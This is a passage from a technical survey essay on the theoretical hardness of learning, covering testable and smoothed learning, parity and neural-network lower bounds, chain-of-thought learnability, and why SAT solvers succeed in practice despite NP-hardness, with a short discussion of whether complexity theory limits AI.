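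Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's solution, testable learning, pairs the learner with a test of the data. If the inputs are Gaussian, the test must accept them with high probability. Whatever the inputs are, it must be unlikely that the test accepts them and the learner's error exceeds opt + ε. The test may accept inputs that are not Gaussian if the learner succeeds on them.

This freedom makes the test feasible. Fully checking that 100 bits are uniform takes roughly 2^50 examples, about 10^15, and no finite number suffices to check that inputs are Gaussian. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan check only the low-degree moments, which are averages of products of a few features, such as how often two words occur together. They prove that if these averages are close to those of a Gaussian, low-degree polynomials approximate every halfspace well enough for regression to work. Their algorithm runs in time $n^{\tilde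 O(1/\varepsilon^4)}$, and later researchers reduced the exponent to $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)$, the same as without a test.

Testing can also take much more time. Under a monotone rule, adding a word can turn legitimate mail into spam but never the reverse. Learning such rules on uniform inputs takes time exponential in roughly the square root of n, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any learner with a test needs time exponential in n.

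*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) generalises testable learning. Its test checks only for differences between the data and the assumed distribution that some rule in a chosen class can detect. With this test, a learner that can request labels for inputs it chooses can return a halfspace or decision tree, whereas earlier testable learners might return another kind of rule. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) applies testing to a milder kind of label error, in which each label is wrong at random with a probability below one half.

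A test for uniform inputs would probably reject real mail, since most words occur in far fewer than half of all messages. The rejection would mean only that the guarantee doesn't apply, and learning from the mail might still be easy.

### Disregarding fragile rules

Smoothed analysis keeps the inputs nearly arbitrary and lowers the standard of success. In the version that Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, introduced, the learner competes only with rules that still work after a small random change to the input. Its error must be at most $\mathrm{opt}_\sigma + \varepsilon$, where

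$$\mathrm{opt}_\sigma=\inf_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x+\sigma z)\neq y]\right].$$

Here z is Gaussian noise, σ is its size, and f ranges over the class of rules. The learner sees the original examples, and the noise affects only the standard it has to meet. With σ = 0 this is ordinary agnostic learning.

The inputs only have to be concentrated, which means that extreme values are very rare. Some of the distributions that theorists use in hardness proofs meet this condition, but those proofs depend on rules that encode a hard problem in exact details of the input, and slight noise destroys those details. The rules being learned must also depend on only a few directions in the input space and have a reasonably smooth boundary, as halfspaces do. The same method cut the time for ordinary agnostic learning of rules that combine k halfspaces with "and" from exponential in k to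 quasi-polynomial, provided that inputs keep a minimum distance from the boundary.

The running time rises steeply as the noise level $\sigma$ shrinks. For halfspaces in $d$ dimensions, the best known running time is $d^{\tilde O(1/\sigma^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2026) proves that this is close to optimal, even for Gaussian inputs, among algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data, as many machine learning methods do.

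Gaussian noise makes little sense for strings of bits, so Kou and Meka (2025), in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, flip bits at random instead. Their algorithm for learning halfspaces runs in time polynomial in n when the noise and the accuracy are fixed, again for concentrated inputs. Earlier algorithms for bit strings needed strong assumptions such as independent bits.

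This guarantee is more useful when good rules stay accurate under the noise. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if every pixel changes slightly, but removing the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Parity functions are an extreme case. If 50 bits matter and each flips with probability 0.05, even the correct parity function is wrong 49.7 per cent of the time, so a learner that guesses at random would nearly meet the standard. Hirahara's vaults also use parity functions, and if those depend on many bits, guessing would nearly meet a smoothed standard there too.

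### From random bits to human data

The hardness result for DNF formulas has the same form as the Ingenia theorem, but the apparent hardness disappears when the inputs are uniformly distributed, even though the target functions stay the same. This is a precise mathematical counterpart to Guerzhoy's objection to van Rooij and colleagues.

The learner often doesn't need to know the input distribution. Polynomial regression is the same procedure on uniform, Gaussian and weakly correlated inputs, and only the proof that it works depends on the distribution. This matters for learning human behaviour because nobody can write down the distribution of situations people encounter. An engineer could still succeed if that distribution had the properties the proof assumes, even without being able to prove that it did.

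These running times, however, depend on conditions such as independence or weak correlation and on restricted target functions, so they do not carry over to human data. For example, constant-depth circuits of reasonable size can't even approximate the parity of many bits, but a patient person can count whether a list has an odd or even number of items, so these circuits can't describe everything people do. AI-by-Learning allows far more target functions, including ciphers, and some of these remain hard to learn even when the inputs are uniform.

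## When does learning stay hard even on simple inputs?

Uniformly random inputs make DNF formulas far easier to learn, but they help much less with parity functions. Theorists have used parities and similar functions to prove that neural networks can be hard to train even on Gaussian inputs.

### Parity with and without noise

On 100 uniformly random bits, two parity functions agree only half the time, even if their sets of positions differ in just one place. A learner that has found 49 of the 50 relevant positions therefore predicts no better than a coin toss, so it can't tell from its accuracy that it is close.

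Linear algebra makes a search unnecessary. Let $s_i$ be 1 if position i counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives an equation in 100 unknowns:

$$s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + \dots + s_{100}x_{100} = y \pmod 2.$$

Gaussian elimination adds equations together to remove one unknown after another. It needs 100 equations, none of which follows from the others, and 110 random examples include that many with a probability above 99.9 per cent. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

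Now suppose that noise flips a tenth of the outputs. A sum of 50 equations is correct only if an even number of them are wrong, which happens 50.0007 per cent of the time, so elimination gives useless answers. With 100 bits, the learner could instead pick 100 examples at random, hope that none is wrong, solve the equations and check the result on other examples. This takes about 38,000 attempts, which is easy for a computer. With 1,000 bits, it takes about 6 × 10^45 attempts.

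The best known general method, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2000, keeps the number of additions small. It collects a huge number of examples and adds pairs that match on a whole block of bits, which cancels the block. If we divide 1,000 bits into eight blocks, each final equation combines only 128 examples, but finding enough matches takes around 2^125 examples, or 4 × 10^37. In general, the running time is $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, barely better than exponential.

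Parity is much easier to learn when only a few bits matter. If the learner knows that exactly three of the 100 bits are relevant, it can try all 161,700 candidates. A wrong candidate fits each example with probability one half, so 24 examples eliminate every wrong one with a probability of 99 per cent. Noise only raises the number of examples to a few hundred. With 50 relevant bits, there are about 10^29 candidates, which is far too many to try.

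### Learners that use only averages

Gradient descent reduces error step by step rather than by solving equations. At each step it estimates how the average error over the data would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Kearns's statistical-query model describes learners of this kind. The learner may ask for the average of any quickly computed quantity φ(x, y) over the data distribution, and gets an answer correct to within a tolerance τ.

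Such a learner cannot find a large parity even without noise. If we write outputs as +1 and −1, each answer depends on the target only through the target's correlation with some function g that the learner has chosen. The squares of g's correlations with all 2^100 parities add up to at most 1, so with τ = 0.001, at most a million parities can have a correlation large enough to notice. For any other target, "zero" is an acceptable answer. Each query therefore rules out at most a million of the 10^30 candidates, and even a billion queries would leave almost all of them.

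*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) mentions highly specialised networks that learn parities by simulating Gaussian elimination. Elimination succeeds because it uses the exact bits of individual examples, which averaging discards.

Shoshani and Shamir describe two gaps between Kearns's theorem and actual training. The theorem allows worst-case errors in the answers, whereas real errors are mostly random. It also shows only that each learner fails on some parity, but in practice gradient descent fails even on a particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir prove, without unproved assumptions, that for any fixed parity the number of training steps must be exponential in the number of relevant bits. The result covers networks with one hidden layer of units between input and output, trained by gradient descent with random perturbations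 from random Gaussian starting weights. Such a network could compute the parity of 100 bits exactly with 101 hidden units, but training doesn't find the right weights.

Learning stays hard when the gradients are too small to be useful. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study this in tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network whose units combine their inputs by multiplication. They prove that from any imperfect setting of the weights, some path leads to a lower error without the error increasing along the way. But around a half-learned parity of n bits, a small change of size t in the weights changes the error by at most roughly $t^{n/2}$. With 100 bits and t = 0.1, that is about $10^{-50}$.

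### Neural networks on Gaussian inputs

These problems also occur with Gaussian inputs, which are numbers rather than bits and have a smooth distribution. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, showed this using targets that look like stripes. The output is a wave such as $\cos(2\pi\langle w, x\rangle)$, where the hidden vector w sets the direction and spacing of the stripes. If a guess differs from w by a vector of length 1, the two waves have a correlation of about 3 in a billion. A learner would need around 10^17 examples to detect that correlation by averaging.

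Shamir's theorem holds without any complexity assumption and applies to any method that relies on gradients of the squared error, whatever network it trains. The part of the gradient that depends on the direction of w shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs and the length of w grow. *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (2025) extends the result for Gaussian inputs to all non-quantum learners that use only correlations with the output.

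Shamir also considered well-behaved targets with arbitrary inputs. He studied learners whose predictions do not change when the data is stretched or rotated. Assuming that random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute, he proved that these learners fail on some input distribution even when the target is a single known function from a broad family of small networks. He concluded that explaining why gradient methods work in practice will require assumptions about both inputs and targets.

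*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) proves a hardness result for ordinary networks with one hidden layer of m units, rather than for stripes. Each network uses about log m of the n inputs, and adds and subtracts units so that networks built from different choices of inputs are exactly uncorrelated. With 1,000 inputs and 1,024 units, each network uses 10 inputs, and there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose them. Again without unproved assumptions, gradient descent on the squared error needs $n^{\Omega(\log m)}$ queries, which is more than any polynomial once m grows with n.

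Goel and colleagues note that the statistical-query model does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which looks at individual examples. Abbe and Sandon had shown that stochastic gradient descent can imitate any polynomial-time learner, so proving without assumptions that it must fail would also prove that P differs from NP.

*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) starts from a cryptographic assumption so that its hardness results apply to every efficient learner. A local pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret string into a much longer one, computing each output bit from a few bits of the secret at publicly known random positions. The paper assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the output from truly random bits.

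The proof turns each set of positions into an input and the matching output bit into its label. If the bits come from the generator, a small network that contains the secret predicts them, so a successful learner would do well on fresh examples, which no learner can do if the bits are random. Testing the learner would therefore distinguish the generator's bits from random ones. The proof hides these examples among ordinary ones so that the inputs still follow a Gaussian distribution. Therefore, no polynomial-time learner, whatever form its answer takes, can learn all networks with three hidden layers and $n^\epsilon$ units, for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$.

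Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can beat a coin toss by any fixed margin on all three-layer circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, even when the inputs are uniform random bits. This is compatible with the low-degree algorithm of Linial and colleagues, because that algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time. The assumption also implies that finite automata, the machines that recognise regular languages, are hard to learn on uniform bits, even if the learner only has to beat a coin toss by a margin that shrinks polynomially.

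Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, needed only two hidden layers. Their method uses the fact that the signs of Gaussian numbers are uniform random bits. A network can apply a hard rule for bits, such as a parity, to the signs of its inputs. It cannot compute a sign exactly near zero, because its output changes continuously, so it outputs zero whenever an input is too close to call. They prove two theorems about such networks:

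- Without any assumption, every statistical-query learner needs more than polynomially many queries or unrealistically precise answers.
- No polynomial-time learner of any kind succeeds if a problem called Learning with Rounding is hard. It asks for a secret hidden in linear equations whose results someone has rounded.

Chen and colleagues also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, somewhat deeper networks stay hard to learn even if the learner can query them on any input. However, the networks in this proof grow with the number of input variables. For networks without constant terms, the paper cites a learning algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of input variables when network size and accuracy are fixed.

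*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) returns to one hidden layer and shows that, with a small amount of noise, no polynomial-time learner can do noticeably better than always predicting the average output. The proof assumes that no efficient quantum algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, even to within a polynomial factor. It also requires the network's width to grow slightly faster than the square root of the number of inputs, but the noise can be as small as any fixed inverse polynomial.

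Their hard networks reproduce Shamir's stripes. Noise matters for much the same reason as with parity. Without noise, algorithms that find short lattice vectors can recover the direction of a cosine wave, but these algorithms fail under ordinary measurement error.

### Data on a curve

Real data may have simpler structure than Gaussian data. According to the manifold hypothesis, data with many features lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. For example, photographs of a rotating cup each have thousands of pixels but might vary in only a few ways.

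Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, show that learning can be hard even when the inputs have low dimension. They construct a one-dimensional curve that winds through exponentially many corners of a cube, changing one bit at a time. A random point on the curve gives a nearly uniform string of bits, so the target can again be a parity. Any statistical-query learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, at a fixed tolerance, to learn networks with one hidden layer on such inputs. This result needs no unproved assumption, while a second version covers all efficient learners under a cryptographic assumption.

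The difficulty comes from the length of the curve. If polynomially many samples can cover a surface of fixed dimension, learning is easy because the learner can find the nearest sample and copy its output. This works because the output of a network with a fixed number of layers and moderate weights cannot change much between nearby inputs. Whether the samples can cover the surface depends on its "reach", which limits how sharply it bends and how close its folds come to each other. If the reach grows faster than the square root of the number of features, the surface is small enough to cover. If it grows more slowly, the long, winding curves that make learning hard are possible.

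Kiani and colleagues confirmed both cases by training networks. When the inputs lay on a ten-dimensional sphere, 1,000 examples gave low error however many features the inputs had, even though the target functions came from a class that is hard to learn on Gaussian inputs. When the inputs lay on the winding curve, training failed once there were many features, even with fresh examples at every step. The researchers suspect that real data lie between these cases, where nobody knows whether learning is always feasible.

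### From all inputs to all rules

These theorems answer part of Guerzhoy's objection, because they don't depend on strange inputs. But they still require one learner to handle many cases. For a fixed input distribution D₀ and a class C of target functions, they show that no efficient learner L satisfies

$$\exists L\ \forall f \in C:\ L \text{ succeeds on } (D_0, f).$$

Here the learner must succeed on every rule in C, rather than on every input distribution. If human behaviour follows one rule in C, or a small family of them, a learner could succeed on it even if it fails on the parities and stripes. A learner can have any single target built in, so the single-target hardness results of Shamir and of Shoshani and Shamir apply only to particular kinds of algorithm.

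Still, these results are stronger than a typical worst-case theorem. A statistical-query learner fails on nearly all parities, not just a few. The proofs use families in which most rules are hard to learn, but these families are small, carefully chosen parts of C.

The difficulty of learning a network does not always depend on its exact weights. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) gives evidence that small networks with random weights can be hard for every efficient algorithm to learn, though on non-Gaussian inputs. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) proves, assuming local pseudorandom generators, that some deeper networks stay hard to learn on Gaussian inputs even after random noise has changed their weights. But random weights are no better a model of human behaviour than random inputs are. Furman and colleagues infer from the success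 of deep learning that practical targets must have some property that the worst cases lack, but nobody has fully identified it.

Simple laws do not by themselves make learning easy. *On the Learnability of Causal Domains* (Michael, 2007) considers environments governed by rules such as "if the switch is on and the wire is intact, current flows". One effect can trigger another, and the learner sees only the first and last states. Each rule has at most two conditions, only one rule contains a "not", and the chain of effects is about log n steps long, where n is the number of features. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, no efficient learner can recognise genuine changes noticeably better than chance, even if it can control part of the starting state.

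The learner in Michael's theorem must still succeed for every distribution of starting states as well as every rule. He describes the result as a worst case and says that only experiments can determine how closely real environments resemble it. His proof also requires the intermediate states to be hidden.

### Showing the steps

People often show intermediate steps, such as the carried digits in a sum or the lines of a proof. Suppose a person computes the parity of 50 out of 100 bits by going through those 50 in order and writing down the running result after each one. The result changes at a given step exactly when that step's bit is 1. The learner can identify the bit by finding which of the 100 is 1 in exactly those examples where the result changes.

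This replaces a search through 2^100 parities with 50 searches through 100 bits. Twenty examples are enough to eliminate every wrong bit with over 99 per cent probability. The learner can also compare how often each bit matches, because the right bit matches every time and the others match half the time. If noise flips a tenth of the written results, the right bit still matches 82 per cent of the time, and a few hundred examples are enough to identify it.

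Neural networks can benefit in the same way. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) that gradient descent can learn parities if the training data include the intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) that, with such data, a simple transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn a parity in one training step.

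The advantage extends well beyond parity. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers one threshold unit that repeatedly reads a string of bits and adds another bit to it. With a suitable encoding of the input, this unit can carry out any polynomial-time computation. If the learner sees only the final bit, learning is intractable, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. If it sees every bit, each step is a correctly labelled example of the same halfspace, so learning takes polynomial time.

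This helps with Guerzhoy's example of people who carry out algorithms. A clerk's cipher may be unlearnable from messages and their encrypted versions, but much easier to learn from the clerk's written working, provided the steps are small and reveal the computation. Zhao argues that code is a good subject for machine learning partly because the model is given the correct next symbol at every point, instead of a single label for the whole program. But a finished program does not record how the programmer thought of it, and people who recognise a face cannot write down how they did it.

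Van Rooij and colleagues' definition of behaviour leaves room for written working, but their proof uses only single-bit behaviours, which have none.

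## What does practical SAT solving show about worst-case hardness?

Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem in Guerzhoy's comparison with logical formulas, is the best-known example of a gap between worst-case theory and practice. No known algorithm solves every instance quickly, yet engineers routinely use SAT solvers on formulas with millions of variables.

### The satisfiability problem

A SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of literals joined by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to the variables makes at least one literal true in every clause. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the clauses, so SAT is in NP.

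In 1971, Stephen Cook proved that SAT is also NP-hard. Problems that are both in NP and NP-hard are called NP-complete. A circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates can carry out any check that runs in polynomial time, and a few clauses describe each gate. An "and" gate with inputs a and b and output c is described by the clauses "not c or a", "not c or b" and "c or not a or not b". A final clause requires the circuit to output "yes". Together, the clauses form a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the original problem has a solution. Engineers also translate problems into SAT. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) mentions software verification, circuit comparison and the choice of compatible software packages.

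Formulas with two literals per clause are easy. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", take

$$(a \lor b)\land(\lnot b \lor c)\land(\lnot c \lor a)\land(\lnot a \lor d).$$

If a is false, the first clause makes b true, the second makes c true, and the third makes a true, which is a contradiction. So a must be true, which makes d true. Setting b to false satisfies the one remaining clause.

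This works for any such formula. If the solver follows all the consequences of a guess without reaching a contradiction, every clause that contains a variable set so far is already true, so the solver never has to revise the guess. A formula with 1,000 variables needs at most 2,000 guesses.

With three literals, setting a to false only shortens "a or b or c" to "b or c", which forces nothing. A guess may therefore cause a contradiction only after many more guesses. Three-literal clauses can also express any formula, because a new variable x can split a longer clause. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or x" and "not x or c or d". So 3-SAT is NP-complete as well.

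### Conflict-driven clause learning

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the mid-1990s. Suppose that a solver has to choose software packages under three rules. If P and R are installed, S must be too. If P and S are installed, T must be too. R, S and T do not work together. Each rule is a clause of three literals, such as "not P or not R or S". The solver could proceed as follows:

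1. It guesses that P is in, then an unrelated package Q, then R.
2. It works out the consequences. The first rule forces S in, and the second forces T in.
3. It finds a conflict, because the third rule forbids R, S and T together.
4. It traces the conflict back to its causes. T followed from P and S, and S followed from P and R, so P and R are enough to cause the conflict. The solver adds a new clause, "not P or not R".
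5. It jumps back to the point where it had chosen only P. The new clause immediately rules out R.

The learned clause keeps the solver from repeating the same conflict. If the solver had guessed whether to install 30 unrelated packages between P and R, simple backtracking might have met that conflict again for each of the billion or so combinations of those guesses.

A CDCL solver derives its learned clauses by resolution, a rule that infers "w or u" from "v or w" and "not v or u". Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that a CDCL solver that finds a formula unsatisfiable has in effect written a resolution proof. The solver therefore needs at least as much time as it takes to write the shortest such proof, however well it guesses.

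### How well solvers do

*On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that CDCL solvers easily solve industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses. Ten million variables have 2^10,000,000 possible assignments, a number with about three million digits. The paper calls the gap between theory and practice a central problem in solver research. Antonina Kolokolova, one of its co-authors, also co-authored the Ingenia theorem.

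Researchers have held regular SAT competitions since 2002. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the main track solved 327 of 400 problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. Its developers had used language models to improve an existing solver. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let AI agents rewrite whole solvers, using only the 2024 competition's solvers and problems. Their best solver solved 347 of the 2025 problems, while the official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines.

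In 2026, the main-track winner solved 276 problems, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). The organisers choose new problems each year, so a lower total than in earlier years does not show a decline. A solver running on 32 processor cores for up to 1,000 seconds solved 300, and one running on 800 cores for up to 200 seconds solved 301. The 800-core solver was allowed five times as much processor time per problem but solved only one more. Coordinating the cores takes some of the extra time, but the unsolved problems are probably also much harder than the solved ones.

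*Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how solving time grows with problem size, which competition results do not show. The researchers took 766 hardware verification problems, in which a solver must determine whether a circuit can reach a faulty state within K steps, and generated formulas for every K from 1 to 100. Solving time grew linearly in 333 cases, faster than linearly but still polynomially in 268, and exponentially in 148. They could not classify the other 17. These trends may not hold for K above 100, and the researchers had switched off some of the solver's features. Still, solving time seems to grow exponentially for about a fifth of these industrial problems.

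### Backdoors and treewidth

Small backdoors are one possible explanation for why so many industrial formulas are easy. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once they have values, let simple deduction settle the rest. A solver that knew a backdoor of ten variables would need to try at most 1,024 combinations. Some structured formulas do have small backdoors, but Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) report in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that industrial formulas often have large ones, and that backdoor size correlates only weakly with running time. Mull and colleagues note that backdoors are hard to measure, which has limited the experiments.

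Another candidate is treewidth. If we link every two variables that share a clause, treewidth measures how far the resulting network is from a tree. When it is small, an algorithm can solve the formula piece by piece in time exponential in the treewidth but linear in the formula's length. However, many industrial formulas with large treewidth are easy for CDCL solvers.

CDCL also scales worse than another algorithm would on some of Zhang and colleagues' circuits. Their formulas are chains of similar pieces, one for each step, so treewidth need not grow with the number of steps, K. An algorithm that uses this would take time linear in K on all 766 problems, but CDCL took exponential time on 148 of them.

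### Community structure

A formula has community structure if its variables fall into groups and few clauses connect different groups. The usual measure is modularity, the share of links that lie within groups minus the share expected there if links were random. A network of c equal, separate groups has a modularity of 1 − 1/c. Industrial formulas have high modularity, unlike random ones, and solvers tend to be faster when modularity is high.

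Mull and colleagues showed that high modularity does not guarantee an easy formula. They start with any formula and add a new variable x, along with the clause "x or y or z" for every pair of old variables y and z. Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when it was before, but every variable now shares a clause with every other. They then combine 100 copies of this formula, each with different variable names. The result has a modularity of 0.99 and is as hard to solve as the original.

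This is a worst-case argument, and such formulas may never come up in practice. So Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas with built-in communities, which other researchers had proposed as a model of industrial formulas. They proved that CDCL solvers take exponential time on nearly all the unsatisfiable ones if the number of communities grows more slowly than the tenth root of the number of variables.

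That condition is restrictive, since the tenth root of a million is only about four. In experiments by Mull and colleagues that went beyond this limit, solving time still grew exponentially, but it depended mostly on the size of the communities. With communities of about 270 variables, formulas with 165,000 variables took only about three times as long as formulas with 3,000. Mull and colleagues concede that community structure might reduce the time from, say, $2^{n^{1/2}}$ to $2^{n^{1/4}}$. Both are exponential, but for 10,000 variables the first is $2^{100}$ steps and the second is about a thousand.

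Li and colleagues described formulas in finer detail by dividing communities into smaller communities. A statistical model based on this description accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of solving time. In formulas they generated themselves, raising the size of the smallest communities from 15 to 20 variables increased solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000. But they also constructed hard formulas that these measures would classify as easy. Zhang and colleagues later found high modularity in both the linear and the exponential hardware problems.

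### Proofdoors

The latest candidate is the proofdoor, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2026. To prove that two circuits for x + y and y + x always agree, a solver can work through them in chunks, keeping only a summary of what it has established so far. A proofdoor is a division into chunks together with these summaries. If the summaries are short and the chunks are simple enough, the formula has a resolution proof of polynomial length, and an idealised CDCL solver that makes the right guesses can find it in polynomial time.

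Zhang and colleagues tested this on their hardware problems. Where solving time grew linearly, the solver usually built up small proofdoors as it ran. The proofdoors the researchers sampled grew exponentially on the problems where solving time did. Scrambling an easy formula led to larger proofdoors and slower solving.

This is the best match between theory and measurement so far, but it is hard to use for prediction. It covers only unsatisfiable formulas, a poor choice of chunks can make the summaries exponentially long, and deciding whether a formula has a proofdoor of a given size is NP-hard.

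### Formulas that stay hard

In other cases, solvers fail as theory predicts. The pigeonhole formula for 20 holes states that 21 pigeons each have a hole and no two share one. It has 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, which is tiny by industrial standards, and it is unsatisfiable because there are more pigeons than holes. But resolution cannot express this counting argument concisely. The shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially with the number of holes, so every solver that relies on resolution alone takes exponential time.

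Parity constraints can cause the same difficulty. CDCL may need exponentially long proofs for them, although Gaussian elimination solves them easily.

As the number of clauses per variable increases, random formulas go from usually satisfiable to usually unsatisfiable. For three-literal clauses, this change happens at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and solving times peak near this threshold. In 1988, Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that random unsatisfiable formulas almost always require exponentially long resolution proofs. This average-case result needs no unproved assumption. It supports, for one family of algorithms, the assumption that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz used for their hardness result on DNF formulas.

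Cryptographic formulas show that a formula can come from an efficient, man-made process and still be very hard to solve. They are the most relevant to human data because they are neither random nor contrived to defeat a solver. A hash function such as SHA-256 is a short, efficient computation that people designed and use every day. If we translate its circuit into clauses and fix the output, a satisfying assignment gives an input with that hash. Solving such formulas quickly would break the hash function. Li and colleagues found that these formulas are hard for CDCL and that their model accounted for only 48 per cent of the variation in solving time, the lowest figure for any category. They could not identify which structural feature makes these formulas hard.

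### Solvers for a single source

Green and colleagues tested how much a solver gains from handling only one source of formulas. They took 189 families from two decades of competitions, gave an AI agent 80 per cent of each family's formulas, and had it write a solver for that family alone. A solver cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half to make. The score was a solver's running time, with a penalty for unsolved formulas. On formulas the agents had not seen, the specialised solvers' average score was five times better than that of the best general solver for each family, even counting the time to check the answers. A solver that combined over a hundred early specialised solvers won the category for satisfiable formulas at the 2026 competition.

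The specialists mostly recovered the original problem from the clauses. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting the rooks and the rows, which avoids the pigeonhole difficulty. On a family of parity formulas, the specialist scored about 323,000 times better than the general solver. But most specialists are useless on other families, and only 27 of the 189 attempted more than half of them. One family had a single formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, which happened to be in the test set. The specialist for that family scored 10,000 times worse than the general solver with that formula included, and twice as well without it.

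### What carries over to learning

A SAT solver specialized for one source of formulas resembles a learner whose inductive bias suits one kind of data. It can do very well on formulas from that source while failing on those from most other sources, and no theorem about all formulas rules out such a solver.

So SAT supports one part of Guerzhoy's objection, that NP-hardness alone does not predict how hard a particular source of instances will be. SAT instances include hardware formulas whose solving time grows linearly, others whose solving time grows exponentially, and encodings of hash functions that nobody can invert. But this gives no reason to expect human data to be an easy source. Researchers learned which hardware formulas are easy by running solvers on larger and larger ones, and they still can't reliably tell from a formula's structure how hard it will be. Finding out whether human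 behaviour is an easy source would require measuring how learners perform as situations become more complex.

SAT's practical record may also be too favourable a guide to learning from human data. Engineers can rewrite a problem until a solver can handle it, or abandon the approach where it keeps failing. They can also check every answer, so a solver's mistakes are easy to detect. There is no equally simple way to check whether a program behaves like a person in untested situations. Green and colleagues' agents also chose from decades of published algorithms and did not invent new ones. No comparable collection exists for human behaviour as a whole.

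### Does complexity theory limit AI in practice?

Many hardness results cover randomised algorithms as well as deterministic ones, and some cover typical instances, as with random formulas. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far when it concludes from cases like SAT that complexity theory "does not say anything practical" about the limits of AI. It argues that the theory's results concern deterministic algorithms that solve every instance. In the comments, its author accepts that some ciphers may defeat even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would matter in practice.

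Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a more careful version, in response to the argument that AI cannot become much more capable than people because most interesting problems are NP-hard or worse. Gwern lists ways around such hardness, including using randomised algorithms, specialising to the inputs that occur in practice, accepting approximate answers and changing the problem. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. The essay also quotes Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP would limit people as well as computers, and that machines would need only better imperfect heuristics than ours to surpass us.

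In an online discussion of the essay, a complexity theorist who writes as lazygraduatestudent accepted the caveats but argued that many problems are hard in practice and that theory explains why. Their examples were predicting chaotic systems, working out who would win from a random Go position and breaking well-designed ciphers. Gwern replied that random Go positions do not come up naturally and that spies get around ciphers by attacking the computers at either end. The theorist answered that such attacks require access to those computers, so the cipher still limits what an AI can do. But they agreed that an AI doesn't have to solve Go completely to beat people at it.

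Several of Gwern's ways around hardness do not work against the Ingenia theorem. The theorem covers randomised learners and requires only a program slightly better than chance, so neither randomisation nor approximation gets around it. Outperforming people at a hard task doesn't either, because the theorem is about how hard it is to find a human-like program from data. Specialisation might still work, for the reason Guerzhoy gives.

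## How much structure has been measured in human and natural data?

A specialised learner can succeed only if its data have regularities that it can use. Researchers have measured such regularities in text, photographs and other data that people produce or encounter. These measurements can support three different claims:

- The inputs have structure. Photographs, for example, are a tiny and regular part of all possible arrangements of pixels.
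- The link from inputs to outputs has structure. This is so if a short rule gives the name that people would put to each photograph.
- An efficient learner can find that link from examples.

None of these claims guarantees the next. For example, the clerk with the secret key follows a short rule, but no efficient learner can find it if the cipher is secure. For text and photographs there is good evidence for all three claims, although the evidence for the third covers only the tasks researchers have tried. There seem to be no comparable measurements of human behaviour as a whole.

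### Images

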